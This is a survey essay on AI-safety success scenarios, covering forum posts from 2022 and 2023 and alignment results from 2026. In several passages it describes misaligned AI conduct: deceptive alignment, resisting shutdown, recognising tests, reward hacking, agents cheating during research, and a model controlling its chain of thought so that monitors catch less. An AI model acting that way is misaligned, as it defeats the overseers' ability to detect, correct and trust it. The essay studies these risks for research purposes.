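# Success scenarios for transformative AI written on the effective altruism and AI safety forums

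## The 2022 post "What success looks like" and the debate it joined

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence powerful enough to change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. In 2022 nobody had built it, but some who expected it feared an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Much of their argument took place on LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-standing interest in AI, and on the Effective Altruism Forum, where members of the effective altruism movement debate how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many posts described how the arrival of TAI could go wrong. Fewer described success scenarios, in which TAI arrives without such a catastrophe. The best-known collection of these scenarios is *What success looks like*, which Hobbhahn, Räuker and colleagues published on the Effective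 Altruism Forum on 28 June 2022.

Alignment, a term used in the post and the related writing, means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. This is difficult because engineers train modern systems by repeatedly adjusting a network to score well on some measure, rather than writing the behaviour line by line. A system with a high score may have learned the intended goal or another goal that earned the same score, and engineers cannot tell which from the score alone. Alignment also does not guarantee good behaviour, since an aligned system in the hands of someone with bad intentions does what that person wants.

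A person's timelines are their estimate of when TAI will arrive, usually expressed as a probability distribution. Hobbhahn and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a 25% chance of TAI by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2060. On the forums, this person would have "2050 timelines", after the median. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI improves from transformative to far beyond human ability. "What success looks like" measures it as the time between TAI and a system that clearly outperforms people at nearly every task, and suggests that a year or less would count as fast.

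The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. Its importance depends on the assumption that builders care mostly about profit and a little about safety, and so will accept a small tax but avoid a large one. The tax could even be negative if the better-aligned system also worked better.

### Stories of failure, and a gap

*What success looks like* took its inspiration, and clearly its title, from *What failure looks like*, a March 2019 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano told a story in two parts, rather than one in which a malicious machine takes its makers by surprise. In the first part, machine learning makes institutions ever better at hitting targets they can measure, such as reported crime or wealth on paper, and people slowly lose the ability to steer towards anything else. In the second,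 training produces influence-seeking systems that behave well because good behaviour earns them influence, until a war or a cyberattack sets off a cascade of failures beyond repair. Researchers use the term deceptive alignment for this pattern, in which a system behaves well in training because that serves other goals it will pursue later. Christiano later posted *Another (outer) alignment failure story* after a similar story by the researcher Andrew Critch reminded him to. He introduced it as the most recent in a long run of gradually improving stories.

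Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was far gloomier. In "Death with Dignity", from April 2022, he wrote that humanity would not solve alignment or even try very hard, and that people should aim to help it die with slightly more dignity. He measured dignity in the log odds of survival, so a project that doubled a minuscule chance earned one bit. In a warning that bears on success scenarios, he also objected to people who pick a comfortable assumption, plan as if it were true, and justify this by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise. He thought that someone who does this once will do it again at the next unpleasant fact, and will soon be planning for a world very different from the real one.

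On 5 June, Yudkowsky (2022) set out his reasons in a numbered list, *AGI ruin*. *AGI ruin* attributes most of the danger to the need to get alignment right on the "first critical try", because a misaligned system of dangerous ability would kill everyone and leave no second attempt. Yudkowsky did not call the problem impossible in principle, and wrote that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He also saw little use in restraint by the leading developer, since five other actors would have the same destructive capability two years later. He argued that somebody would have to carry out a pivotal act, a single decisive action, usually taken with a powerful AI, that prevents anyone from building a catastrophic AI.

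Holden Karnofsky helped to run Open Philanthropy, a foundation that paid for much of the work on AI risk, and his complaint was of another sort. In February Karnofsky (2022), in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, argued that a shortage of good research on large, vague questions was holding the whole effort back. One of the questions on his list was what a realistic best case would look like. He saw "a big vacuum" where well-considered visions of a good outcome should have been. Such a vision, he guessed, could quickly win the endorsement of AI companies and would be worth billions of dollars of charitable money. (He later wrote a story of his own, *Success without dignity*, in which the world avoids catastrophe largely by luck.)

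Hobbhahn and colleagues open their post with the remark about the vacuum, but they answer a somewhat different question. In his appendix, Karnofsky asks the reader to assume that alignment is solved and cheap and that the people in charge mean well. Even then, he finds it daunting to say what should happen next, such as who may create digital people and whether those people can vote. The six scenarios mostly describe how the world gets to an aligned system, or holds off until it can, and they stop roughly where his question begins. The post describes the good future itself in one sentence, which mentions higher GDP, more leisure and breakthroughs in the life sciences.

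Some earlier work on success scenarios also existed. LessWrong's *AI Success Models*, a topic page whose text dates from November 2021, defines its subject as "proposed paths to an existential win via aligned AI" and contrasts it with threat models, the stories of how AI leads to major problems. The older titles on that page lean towards engineering, including an overview of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI, but Hobbhahn and colleagues wrote more about laws, auditors and treaties than about technical methods.

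### The tree of six scenarios

Marius Hobbhahn, Max Räuker, Yannick Mühlhäuser, Jasper Götting and Simon Grimm wrote "What success looks like" to better understand how a positive scenario could look, find ways to make one more likely, identify subgoals to work towards, and explain their reasoning so that readers could correct it. They wrote that every point could have been its own article and that the scenarios often lack important counterarguments.

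"What success looks like" sorts its scenarios by whether alignment is an obstacle and, if it is, by whether people overcome it together or one player wins the race and decides the outcome for everyone.

- Alignment is no obstacle
  - Easy alignment: more capable models understand human values better and do not develop strong tendencies to seek influence.
  - Alignment by chance: safety research brings no breakthrough, but the first transformative system happens to do what its operators intend.
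- Alignment is hard, and people solve it jointly
  - Layered safeguards: companies and regulators surround AI systems with so many tests and emergency measures that something always catches the failure.
  - Accident and regulation: an AI trading system causes a stock market crash, and governments respond with strict rules that buy time for research.
  - US-China cooperation: the great powers agree to restrict dangerous development until international projects produce an aligned system.
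- Alignment is hard, and one player wins
  - Apollo project: a government programme gets far enough ahead to afford safety work and to bring its rivals to terms.

The stories do not fit the branches as neatly as the diagram suggests. Alignment by chance is on the branch where alignment "won't be a problem", yet luck aligns only the first system. The operators must then use that system to develop ways of aligning later ones, and governments and companies must enforce the use of those methods. In the Apollo scenario, the winner may never have built TAI. Other countries see its head start and find it in their interest to join a regulatory regime, which is close to cooperation between states with one in a stronger position.

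When a reader proposed a scenario in which somebody performs a pivotal act before advanced AI exists, one of the authors replied that they had considered such a scenario and dropped it because it might give the effective altruism community a bad reputation. That concern is part of the reason the post has only one scenario under "one player wins", and it means the six scenarios are not a full list of what the authors thought could happen.

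### How likely the authors thought each scenario

Hobbhahn and colleagues call none of the six scenarios likely, and they give no probabilities. They would like easy alignment to be true but do not expect it. They find their own comparisons in its favour (parents who care for their children, governments that answer to voters) weak, and add that a market failure often does no major harm, while one unaligned AI could be disastrous. They consider layered safeguards more plausible, but the safeguards may fall behind the systems, several AIs may cooperate to fool them, or a bad actor may deliberately use an AI for harm. They rate accident and regulation "somewhat unlikely but more likely than the above scenarios". Alignment by chance "seems unlikely" to them because it requires both luck and a strategy that prevents every deployment of an unaligned system.

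"What success looks like" mostly states conditions for the two scenarios led by governments. US-China cooperation only works if all the relevant powers are highly willing to cooperate and can keep the unwilling in check. The Apollo project is plausible only if states have the interest and the resources. Even then, the authors think it somewhat unlikely that anyone gets far enough ahead, and a state that did might use its advantage badly. The explicit ranking therefore covers only three of the six scenarios, and it is unclear where the other three belong. Accident and regulation ranks above layered safeguards, which rank above easy alignment.

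"What success looks like" ranks accident and regulation first for a reason that counts against the scenario. The post says it is more likely than the scenarios before it "as" governments are implausible candidates to jointly and effectively regulate advanced AI, given its enormous usefulness and the difficulty of regulating so broad a class of technologies. But in the scenario, the accident leads to joint and effective regulation. The reason therefore supports the post's judgment of "somewhat unlikely" but not "more likely than the above".

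Part of the argument may hold. The layered safeguards scenario also depends on governments making safety a priority, and there they do so without a disaster to push them. If governments are as reluctant as "What success looks like" suggests, a disaster would help, which makes the accident scenario more likely than layered safeguards. But the accident scenario also requires a lot of governments once they are alarmed, including a global framework that vets every system above a certain capability. And the argument doesn't apply to easy alignment, which hardly needs regulators. Pessimism about regulation should, if anything, move that scenario up the list. The ranking seems to be a hunch, and the reason given for it seems wrong. No comment under the post discusses the sentence.

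The low marks all round are less damning than they may sound, because each detail added to a scenario is one more thing that can turn out otherwise. Christiano wrote of catastrophe scenarios, including his own, that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely", and the same is true of precise visions of success.

### Catalysts

The longest part of the post is a catalogue of what the authors call catalysts, measures or events that make a good outcome more likely. It has 24 entries, fifteen of them under governance, five technical and four societal. One of the authors told a reader that the order is random and implies no ranking. A table in the post links catalysts to scenarios:

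| Scenario | Catalysts |
|---|---|
| Easy alignment | fast progress in technical solutions |
| Layered safeguards | red teams, auditing firms, bounties, benchmarks, fire alarms, protection for whistleblowers, rules on transparency, contingency plans, security clearances, norms of safety in the AI field |
| Accident and regulation | lobbying, publicity, field building, auditing firms, red teams, benchmarks |
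| Alignment by chance | international treaties, domestic laws, differential technological development |
| US-China cooperation | international treaties, monitoring and control of computing resources, facilitation of international diplomacy |
| Apollo project | facilitation of international diplomacy, security clearances, red teams, domestic laws |

A red team is a group that searches a system for failures before others find them. A fire alarm is a threshold, set in advance, that triggers a warning when a system crosses it. "What success looks like" gives the example of an AI that starts buying lots of resources at once. Bounties reward outsiders who discover safety risks, though outsiders miss a lot when they cannot see the source code. Differential technological development means steering research towards the kinds of AI that prove easier to align, for instance by funding work on them.

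The governance entries in "What success looks like" are most useful where they give both sides of a measure. Lawmakers can adapt domestic laws to local experience, but states may relax them to help their own companies, and the damage from an unaligned AI would cross borders. Treaties are the obvious remedy, and the post points to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency, but it concedes that an equivalent agency for AI could end up underfunded and powerless. It presents a ban on AI with transformative potential as extraordinarily unlikely to succeed, and narrow bans as more promising. A narrow ban, such as one on AI in the chain of decisions over dangerous weapons, could set a precedent.

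"What success looks like" is more optimistic about controlling computing hardware. If trends continued, training a transformative system would require a large concentration of computing power. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and the energy use would be hard to hide. A state, or ideally an international body, could therefore monitor the hardware. To check the systems themselves, the post proposes auditing firms modelled on financial auditors. It acknowledges the familiar conflict of interest but suggests that private auditors might keep up better with a fast-moving field.

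The technical entry on benchmarks proposes a very large collection of tasks, each of which captures some part of alignment. The breadth is meant to counter a known weakness of all benchmarks, which stop measuring what developers care about once developers optimise for them. On the societal side, "What success looks like" calls for AI safety to grow until at least as many academics from outside effective altruism as from inside it work in the field, and until more than 5% of all computer scientists have switched to it. The post also describes two good outcomes for publicity that are hard to combine. In one, a broad and roughly informed public debate puts pressure on policymakers. In the other, the subject stays with experts, as financial regulation largely does, and out of party politics. Both approaches have gone wrong before, the first through disinformation about nuclear power and the second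 through neglect of pandemic preparation before covid.

Red teams appear in three rows of the table, more than any other catalyst, so someone who cannot tell which scenario is coming has some reason to favour them. The reason is not a strong one, because the rows are unweighted and the matching is loose. Six entries in the catalogue appear in no row, including bans, forecasting and safety regulations. Safety regulations are missing even from the accident and regulation row, presumably because regulation is the outcome there. The absence of information security from the Apollo project row is harder to explain. A government's lead is worth little once someone copies its model, and "What success looks like" describes it as plausible that thieves will target the parameters of powerful systems.

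### Ten variables

The post ends with ten variables that influence more than one scenario. Three are timelines, takeoff speed and the size of the alignment tax. Four concern the actors involved: how far nations and companies cooperate, what type of actor develops TAI, how many such actors there are, and how unequal they are in power. The other three are what kind of technical solution works, how important people consider AI in general, and how prominent AI safety is. The post defines each variable and briefly explains why it matters, but doesn't trace how changing it would turn one scenario into another. Readers can work out a few cases from the stories.

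A faster takeoff would turn the layered safeguards scenario into alignment by chance, with bad outcomes possible as well as good ones. Layered safeguards plays out over the ten years after the first TAI, and it ends well as long as the safeguards improve faster than any AI system's ability to fool them. If only a few months separated transformative from far-superhuman AI, auditors and red teams would no longer have time to learn from one failure before the next system arrived, and almost everything would depend on what the first system happened to be like.

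Changing the alignment tax has a similar effect on the alignment by chance scenario. In that scenario the tax turns out to be very small, so most developers adopt the new alignment methods voluntarily. If an aligned system instead took a year longer to build, every company would gain by skipping the methods while its rivals used them, and somebody would have to require them to use the methods. If the companies were in several countries, one government could not do this alone, and success would require something like US-China cooperation. A negative tax would move the scenario towards easy alignment, because companies would choose the aligned system for its performance.

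The two scenarios led by governments both end in an international regime that restricts who may develop advanced AI, but they differ in how evenly power is distributed. If the great powers are roughly equal, each has to want the agreement, whereas a power with a clear lead can threaten the others with extremely serious consequences if they refuse. This requires the others to recognize the lead, and "What success looks like" warns that technological leadership is difficult to judge. A state that thinks it is ahead may press for terms that its rivals will refuse because they think they are level with it.

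The variables also interact. US-China cooperation grows out of rising awareness of what advanced AI could do. But "What success looks like" also predicts that countries will be more eager to build AI, and may take more risks, the more important they believe it is. A campaign to warn a government about the dangers of AI may well make it more eager to build it.

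## Scenarios in which alignment proves easier than expected

In the easy alignment scenario of "What success looks like", AI models understand human values and do not seek influence, and engineers have tools for preventing and diagnosing malfunctions. Some are interpretability tools, which show what the important parts of a large network are computing. Others get a system to report honestly what it knows. Hobbhahn and colleagues note above the scenario that it is hypothetical and does not describe what AI safety research had found.

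Understanding human values is the easiest of these conditions to meet. Any very capable system would probably learn a great deal about people's values, because that helps it predict what they will do. Even pessimists about alignment can accept this, but they doubt that training will make the system care about those values. The scenario therefore depends mainly on the system not seeking influence, and on tools good enough to confirm that it doesn't.

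The post calls the honest-reporting methods "ELK-like tools", after eliciting latent knowledge, a problem that Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described in 2021. The problem is how to train an AI to report what it knows even where people cannot check the answer. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the screen still shows it in place. The AI may have registered the theft, but a person watching the screen believes the diamond is safe. If people train the AI by rewarding the answers they believe to be true, they will reward it for saying that the diamond is safe. The AI then learns to say what a person would believe, which matches what it knows only if the person hasn't been fooled. Nobody had a reliable way to solve this problem in 2022.

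### Parents, voters and customers

Hobbhahn and colleagues support the scenario with cases in which a powerful party serves a weaker one. Parents protect their children because evolution favoured parents who cared. Democratic governments benefit their citizens to win elections, and companies serve consumers to make profits. Parental care took millions of years to evolve, democracies took centuries to build, and well-regulated markets took decades, but the mechanism in each case is simple. An equally simple mechanism might keep AI systems aligned most of the time, and engineers could study the exceptions and step in.

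The only reason given for distrusting these analogies is the damage that a single exception could do, but there are others. Governments need voters to stay in office, and companies need customers to stay in business. An AI system powerful enough to be dangerous might need nothing from people, so this kind of pressure would disappear when it mattered most. Parental care is a better comparison because it concerns what the powerful party wants rather than what it can get away with. But evolution produced parental care after a vast number of failures, none of which put the whole species at risk.

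### Whose goals the system serves

A reader objected that the scenario solves the technical problem but leaves out the political one. The first aligned transformative systems might belong to bad actors, or to well-meaning people with no idea what to do with them. The reader's impression was that nobody knew much about what a company should do once it had succeeded. The company could ask the aligned system for advice, but the reader was nervous about counting on that and thought a full success story should answer these questions. The authors agreed the criticism was fair. They had decided not to address every problem with every approach because the post would have become much longer.

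The objection is more serious than this exchange suggests, because easy alignment makes the political problem worse. A would-be dictator would have as much trouble as anyone else controlling a powerful AI if alignment were hard, but could get an obedient system with little extra effort if it were easy. The phrase "human values" in the scenario obscures this by implying that people agree on them. An AI aligned with its operator would obey the dictator's orders, while one that acted on some shared set of values might refuse them, but somebody would have to choose that set.

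### "Possible miracles"

In October 2022 Akash Wasil and Thomas Larsen posted *Possible miracles*, a longer list of ways things might go well, on the Effective Altruism Forum. Wasil wrote the initial list, and Larsen reviewed it and added points. Wasil found many of the arguments in *AGI ruin* compelling and had spent many hours with colleagues considering how humanity could fail. He thought it would be useful to try thinking in the opposite direction.

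He considered calling the post "Reasons for Hope" or "Possible Victory Conditions", but chose the word "miracles" to convey that he was not particularly confident in the ideas and knew of many counterarguments. He also thought the word had drawbacks, because it suggests a chance of success below 1% and encourages people to wait and hope. He wanted readers to list their own miracles, then work backwards from each one to projects that would make it more likely or help people notice it in time.

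The list has 19 items in three groups. Items 1 to 4 concern new research agendas. The post estimates that the alignment community has fewer than 300 researchers, so a single newcomer with a fresh approach could matter. Better mentoring for people who are reasonably smart but not geniuses could also help. Alignment was also becoming less strange to outsiders, which could attract people who think differently. Items 14 to 19 concern longer timelines. AI companies might agree to do less research on capabilities and more on safety, chips might improve more slowly, or deep learning, the training of large neural networks, might not lead to general AI. Another item is to emulate the brains of alignment researchers on computers and run them a thousand times faster. Akash and Thomas call this risky because the emulated researchers could take power or accidentally build a dangerous AI.

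Working backwards suits some items better than others. Someone who hopes for better mentoring can start a training programme, and someone who hopes that companies will accept specific safety recommendations can build evaluation tools for them. But many of the items on easier alignment (5 to 13) are claims about how neural networks learn. Nobody can make those claims true, so the useful project is to find out whether they are true before anyone relies on them.

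### How alignment might turn out easier

Much alignment theory dates from a time when researchers pictured AI as an agent that maximises a utility function, a numerical score for every outcome. Item 5 of *Possible miracles* is that the large language models of 2022 seemed to work less like agents with a goal than like simulators, which continue a text in the manner of whoever might have written it. The post suggests that people who thought aligning such an agent was impossible now faced a different problem, which might be easier, though it does not claim that simulators are easier to align. It adds that a language model might be strong enough to help with alignment research and still weak enough to align, though Wasil thought it likely that no such model can exist. Item 6 is the hope that something replaces deep learning, and that the new systems are less likely to go wrong when conditions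 differ from their training.

Training may also not select for deceptive alignment (item 7). A deceptive system and one that wants what its developers want can score equally well, so the outcome depends on which of them training reaches more easily. Akash and Thomas suggest that a "corrigibly aligned" system may be the simplest result, even with enough optimisation to produce a superintelligence. Such a system accepts correction from the people in charge, and it does not need a complete account of human values, only a motive to find out what people want and act on it. As evidence, the post cites another researcher's estimates of how likely this is for different network architectures, not an experiment.

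Item 8 relies on Christiano's idea of a basin of corrigibility. A corrigible system with slightly wrong values would help people find and fix the error, so its values would move towards the intended ones, like a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. If the basin is wide, most starting values anywhere near human ones will do. In *AGI ruin*, Yudkowsky expects the opposite, that a capable system will move away from corrigibility. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it cannot achieve the goal afterwards. Experiments on weak systems will not easily settle this disagreement, because a system that could not resist correction anyway has little reason to try.

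According to item 9, interpretability might get easier as networks approach human level, because they may start to use the same abstractions as people. Very simple networks are also readable, so the networks of 2022 would have been at the worst point in between, with confused abstractions. But a system far beyond human level, which people would most need to understand, might use abstractions that no person has.

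The "sharp left turn" of item 10 is a rapid jump in capability that puts a system in situations unlike its training. The fear is that the system's skills will carry over but its good behaviour will not. *Possible miracles* suggests that the jump might be smaller than feared, or that alignment might carry over too. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a long forum essay from 2026, argues for this hope by questioning the assumption that whatever motivates a system must be too complex for that system to understand. The essay's example is its author, who has understood since adolescence that evolution uses hormones to make people form families and is nonetheless happily married with a child.

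The example also gives reason for concern. The author once thought seriously about becoming a sperm donor, which would have spread the author's genes further, but never got around to it. Evolution gave people motives that used to lead to offspring, and only a weak desire for offspring as such. Developers could similarly produce a system firmly attached to things that accompanied good behaviour in training but later stop accompanying it.

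Items 11 and 12 would give researchers more than one attempt, which *AGI ruin* says they will not have. With enough time, they might build a secure sandbox where they can observe a system's deception or sudden betrayal without harm, then try again. This only helps if the system behaves inside the sandbox as it would outside. Or takeoff might be slow, perhaps because computing power limits it, so that people can study fairly advanced systems and try different designs.

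Finally, item 13 is the possibility that existing tools are enough. Very good interpretability, very good adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to make the system fail) and penalties for bad behaviour might work in combination, or one of the theoretical agendas might produce a breakthrough. Akash and Thomas write that calling this a miracle feels especially strange, except to people who are very pessimistic about current work.

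### Automated repair of known failures

Four years later, item 13 has perhaps the strongest experimental support. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. They had AI agents try to fix ten known failures, mostly one at a time, in small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, power seeking, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the measure of success).

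Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on each failure. An agent read a survey of earlier research and the results of the other four, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip and sent it to a separate evaluator. It then started again, for up to 48 hours. A monitor rejected methods that copied answers from a stronger model or used test data. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method closed:

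closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of the fraction closed across three to five benchmarks. This mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed 20%. This comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

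The methods may also have made the models less capable. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability, but their tests were small enough to miss a drop of about ten points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be noise, but drops in all ten runs are hard to attribute to chance, even though some runs shared a starting model. Together they look like a modest alignment tax.

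In a more realistic experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures together in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, after the full training, reaches 72%. The best solution used about 2,400 training examples.

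For failures that people can measure, existing methods and a lot of trial and error can bring substantial improvement. The agents mostly refined published techniques, and 98% of their proposals on sycophancy used the same one. But Chen and colleagues chose these failures because benchmarks for them exist, and they name eliciting latent knowledge as an example of a task too hard to supervise in this way. Their results are therefore little evidence about the honest-reporting tools in Scenario 1. They also did not test whether the improvements last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, and they expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability once failures appear only over days of work. A monitor also flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts as cheating, though none of these became a reported method.

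### Better behaviour that is harder to verify

The leading companies also report that their newest models behave better. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (22 September 2026) reports that the model achieved the best score to date on the company's automated behavioural audit. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reports that the audit covers roughly 2,000 scenarios and that Opus 5.5 improves on recent Claude models on nearly every measure. It is much less likely to overstep its limits or take actions that are hard to reverse. If models were becoming harder to align as they became more capable, one would expect these scores to fall.

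Anthropic's estimate of the danger has nevertheless risen. In a pilot report on the summer of 2025, Anthropic described the risk from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4 as "very low, but not completely negligible". After the disclosure of several incidents, the rating had risen to "low" by the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 gives the same rating. Risk can rise even as average behavior in simulations improves, because a more capable system can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

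Another reason to discount the audit is that the company conducted it itself. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested Opus 5.5 before its release, but it looked at the model's effect on AI research and did not attempt to assess its alignment. A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes Anthropic's admission that this earlier model could often tell tests from real use. This weakens the case for item 11, because a system that behaves well in a sandbox may not behave well outside it.

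A model that rarely oversteps its instructions can still be too willing to follow bad ones, which bears on the reader's question about whose goals an aligned AI serves. For the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production. Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, and it refused malicious requests least often.

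The card is more encouraging about item 12, the hope for time to study advanced systems. Anthropic judges that Opus 5.5 is still far from being able to replace its research scientists and engineers, and its internal measures show no sustained AI-driven doubling in the pace of development. Developers can still test one generation of models and learn from it before they build the next.

OpenAI's results are the most mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which the company began to release on 3 September, calls the model better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. But Astra is harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts. Astra has more control over this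 text than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could sometimes evade monitoring, though OpenAI stresses that it had instructed the model to do so and that it found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text.

These findings are hard to interpret together because a model would receive fewer flags if it behaved better, but also if it became less readable, wherever the flags depend on what it writes down. Gizmodo reports that Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the decline to greater intelligence rather than to a change in the model's architecture. If he is right, the problem will grow with each generation of models. He also wrote that monitoring of this kind "has no good substitute now".

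The decline does not refute item 9, which concerns the inside of the network rather than the text it produces. Interpretability has progressed, and Anthropic used it to help assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But if written reasoning becomes less reliable, researchers will have to rely more on interpretability, which is still far from the complete inspection that Scenario 1 describes.

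Good behaviour in a single model may not be enough either. A study described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that teams of AI agents working towards a common goal produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did.

### An estimate of the remaining work

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* tries to estimate the difficulty directly, using a scale drawn up by the researcher Chris Olah that runs from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP (a famous open problem in computer science) to impossible. The author compares person-years of effort. Making steam engines safe took about 15,000 to 30,000 over two centuries, and rocketry up to the end of Apollo took more than three million. AI safety has taken an estimated 3,600 to 27,000 so far, with a middle value of about 10,000. The author guesses that the work is 10% to 20% done.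 If progress were proportional to effort, the total would be 50,000 to 100,000 person-years, a few times the steam engine figure and a small fraction of the Apollo one.

The numbers are uncertain because they are rough estimates from language models, which disagreed for reasons the author could not find. The method also assumes that the work done so far counts towards the goal. People who put alignment in the same class as P versus NP reject this assumption, because they think alignment needs an insight that hardly anyone is looking for. The author replies that safety in most fields comes from many layers of precautions rather than one discovery, and expects AI to be more like aviation than cryptography. This is a reasonable guess, but aviation engineers could learn from crashes, and AI developers may not be able to learn from failures in the same way.

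*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* reports that its author has become more hopeful over the past five years because of the properties of language models and progress in aligning them. It still concludes that the work will very likely not be finished in time. The author is not comfortable with letting AI systems align themselves unsupervised, and proposes more than doubling the field's growth rate and, if possible, gaining more time.

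## Scenarios in which the first powerful system is safe by luck

The first transformative system may happen to be safe even if researchers run out of time before they solve alignment. "What success looks like", by Hobbhahn and colleagues, describes this outcome in Scenario 4, "alignment by chance". The field of AI safety grows considerably, though more slowly than machine learning, and produces no breakthrough and no usable results on how to deploy a powerful system safely. Developers build transformative AI anyway. By luck, the system infers its operators' intentions fairly accurately and mostly considers plans that they would endorse. People from the AI safety community then convince the operators to use it to develop methods for aligning later systems. Most other developers adopt these methods because the alignment tax is very small, and governments and companies help to enforce them.

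The post names two requirements, luck with the first system and a strategy to prevent every unaligned deployment. People can prepare only the strategy in advance, for instance by deciding what to ask a safe system for and how to get its methods adopted. The strategy needs some luck too, because nobody chooses how large the alignment tax will be.

The scenario does not explain how the operators find out that they were lucky. Research has given them no way to demonstrate safety, so they cannot tell a system that means well from one that is waiting for an opportunity to act against them. A cautious company might even shelve a safe system. Either kind of system would offer to write alignment methods for the next generation. According to *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, enough nearly aligned systems might do millions of person-years of alignment work in a few years, but people would still have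 to supervise, check and replicate it, and in Scenario 4 they are badly equipped to do so.

### Luck as the default

Karnofsky made the fullest case for luck in "Success without dignity" (2023), whose title answers Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity". His earlier success stories depended on good choices by an imagined leading lab and a standards organisation, and here he asked what could happen without them. He describes a "minimal-dignity" future in which the communities and research fields concerned with existential risk from misaligned AI hardly grow in size or influence and make no very surprising discoveries. He thinks humanity would still have a "nontrivial" chance of avoiding an AI takeover, which he puts at more than about 10% in a footnote. He leaves aside other risks from AI.

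He argues that "luck could be enough" should be the strong default, and that the burden of proof lies with anyone who considers catastrophe certain. He reasons that a takeover is a fairly specific event, while the minimal-dignity conditions give little information about how the future will go. This is a good argument against certainty, but weaker support for a figure such as 10%. It also depends on how the outcomes are described, since "people keep control of machines more capable than themselves" is a fairly specific event too.

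A commenter on LessWrong agreed about the burden of proof but did not agree that the default was strong. The commenter argued that people who introduce revolutionary technologies have almost never shown much foresight about the long-term consequences, citing social media companies, which made few efforts to prevent harm to society, and the food industry's part in obesity. Talk of avoiding catastrophe by luck suggests that things would otherwise be fine, but the commenter thought that humanity had never had much control over technological progress. A good outcome would require people to solve massive coordination problems, which would be a radical improvement and not just the absence of an accident. The commenter concluded that the right priors support at least moderate pessimism.

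The history of technology supports the commenter's point about foresight, but it is weaker evidence about takeover. Social media and processed food caused unplanned harm without ending human control of the future, and Karnofsky claims only that humanity might avoid losing that control. The commenter also doubted that anyone could get far by arguing from priors, and thought that arguments about the difficulty of alignment and the speed of takeoff mattered far more.

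Another reader offered what they called a low-quality prior, based on what happened to other species once humans became more intelligent. People farm pigs and chickens in terrible conditions. They nearly wiped out some whales before changing course, they let rats and raccoons thrive by accident, and they look after housecats. Lucky alignment would mean that AI treats humans the way humans treat housecats. The comparison leaves out that developers adjust an AI during training to try to make it behave well, which cats never did to human brains.

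Karnofsky, who did not write the post to reassure anyone, described humanity as not stuck at the bottom of the "logistic success curve", which converts log odds into probability. The curve is nearly flat at the ends and steep in the middle, so doubling the odds of survival would raise a 0.1% chance to about 0.2%, but a 20% chance to 33% (these figures are invented). If humanity is near the middle, ordinary work on security, standards and relations with regulators is very valuable. People who believe that only a miracle can help tend to favour gaining time and finding brilliant researchers with unexpected ideas. Karnofsky suspected that this belief was partly self-serving, because it excuses people from work they dislike.

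Karnofsky expected society to handle AI risk messily, as it has handled most things that ended well. His examples include the eradication of smallpox and the fact that no nuclear weapon has been detonated since 1945 except in tests. He adds that a bednet with gaping holes may still prevent malaria. But the smallpox campaign could fail in one district and try again. Yudkowsky's case for doom is that alignment allows no second attempt, so the examples support Karnofsky's view only if early failures are survivable.

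### The initial alignment problem

Karnofsky's "initial alignment problem" is the task of building the first systems that are both safe and roughly as capable as people. He assumes that developers train these systems as they did in 2023. In generative pretraining, a network learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, it then tries different behaviors, and training strengthens those that score well on a reward based on human judgement. He thinks danger is likely but not certain under this process, and that the outcome depends on four things.

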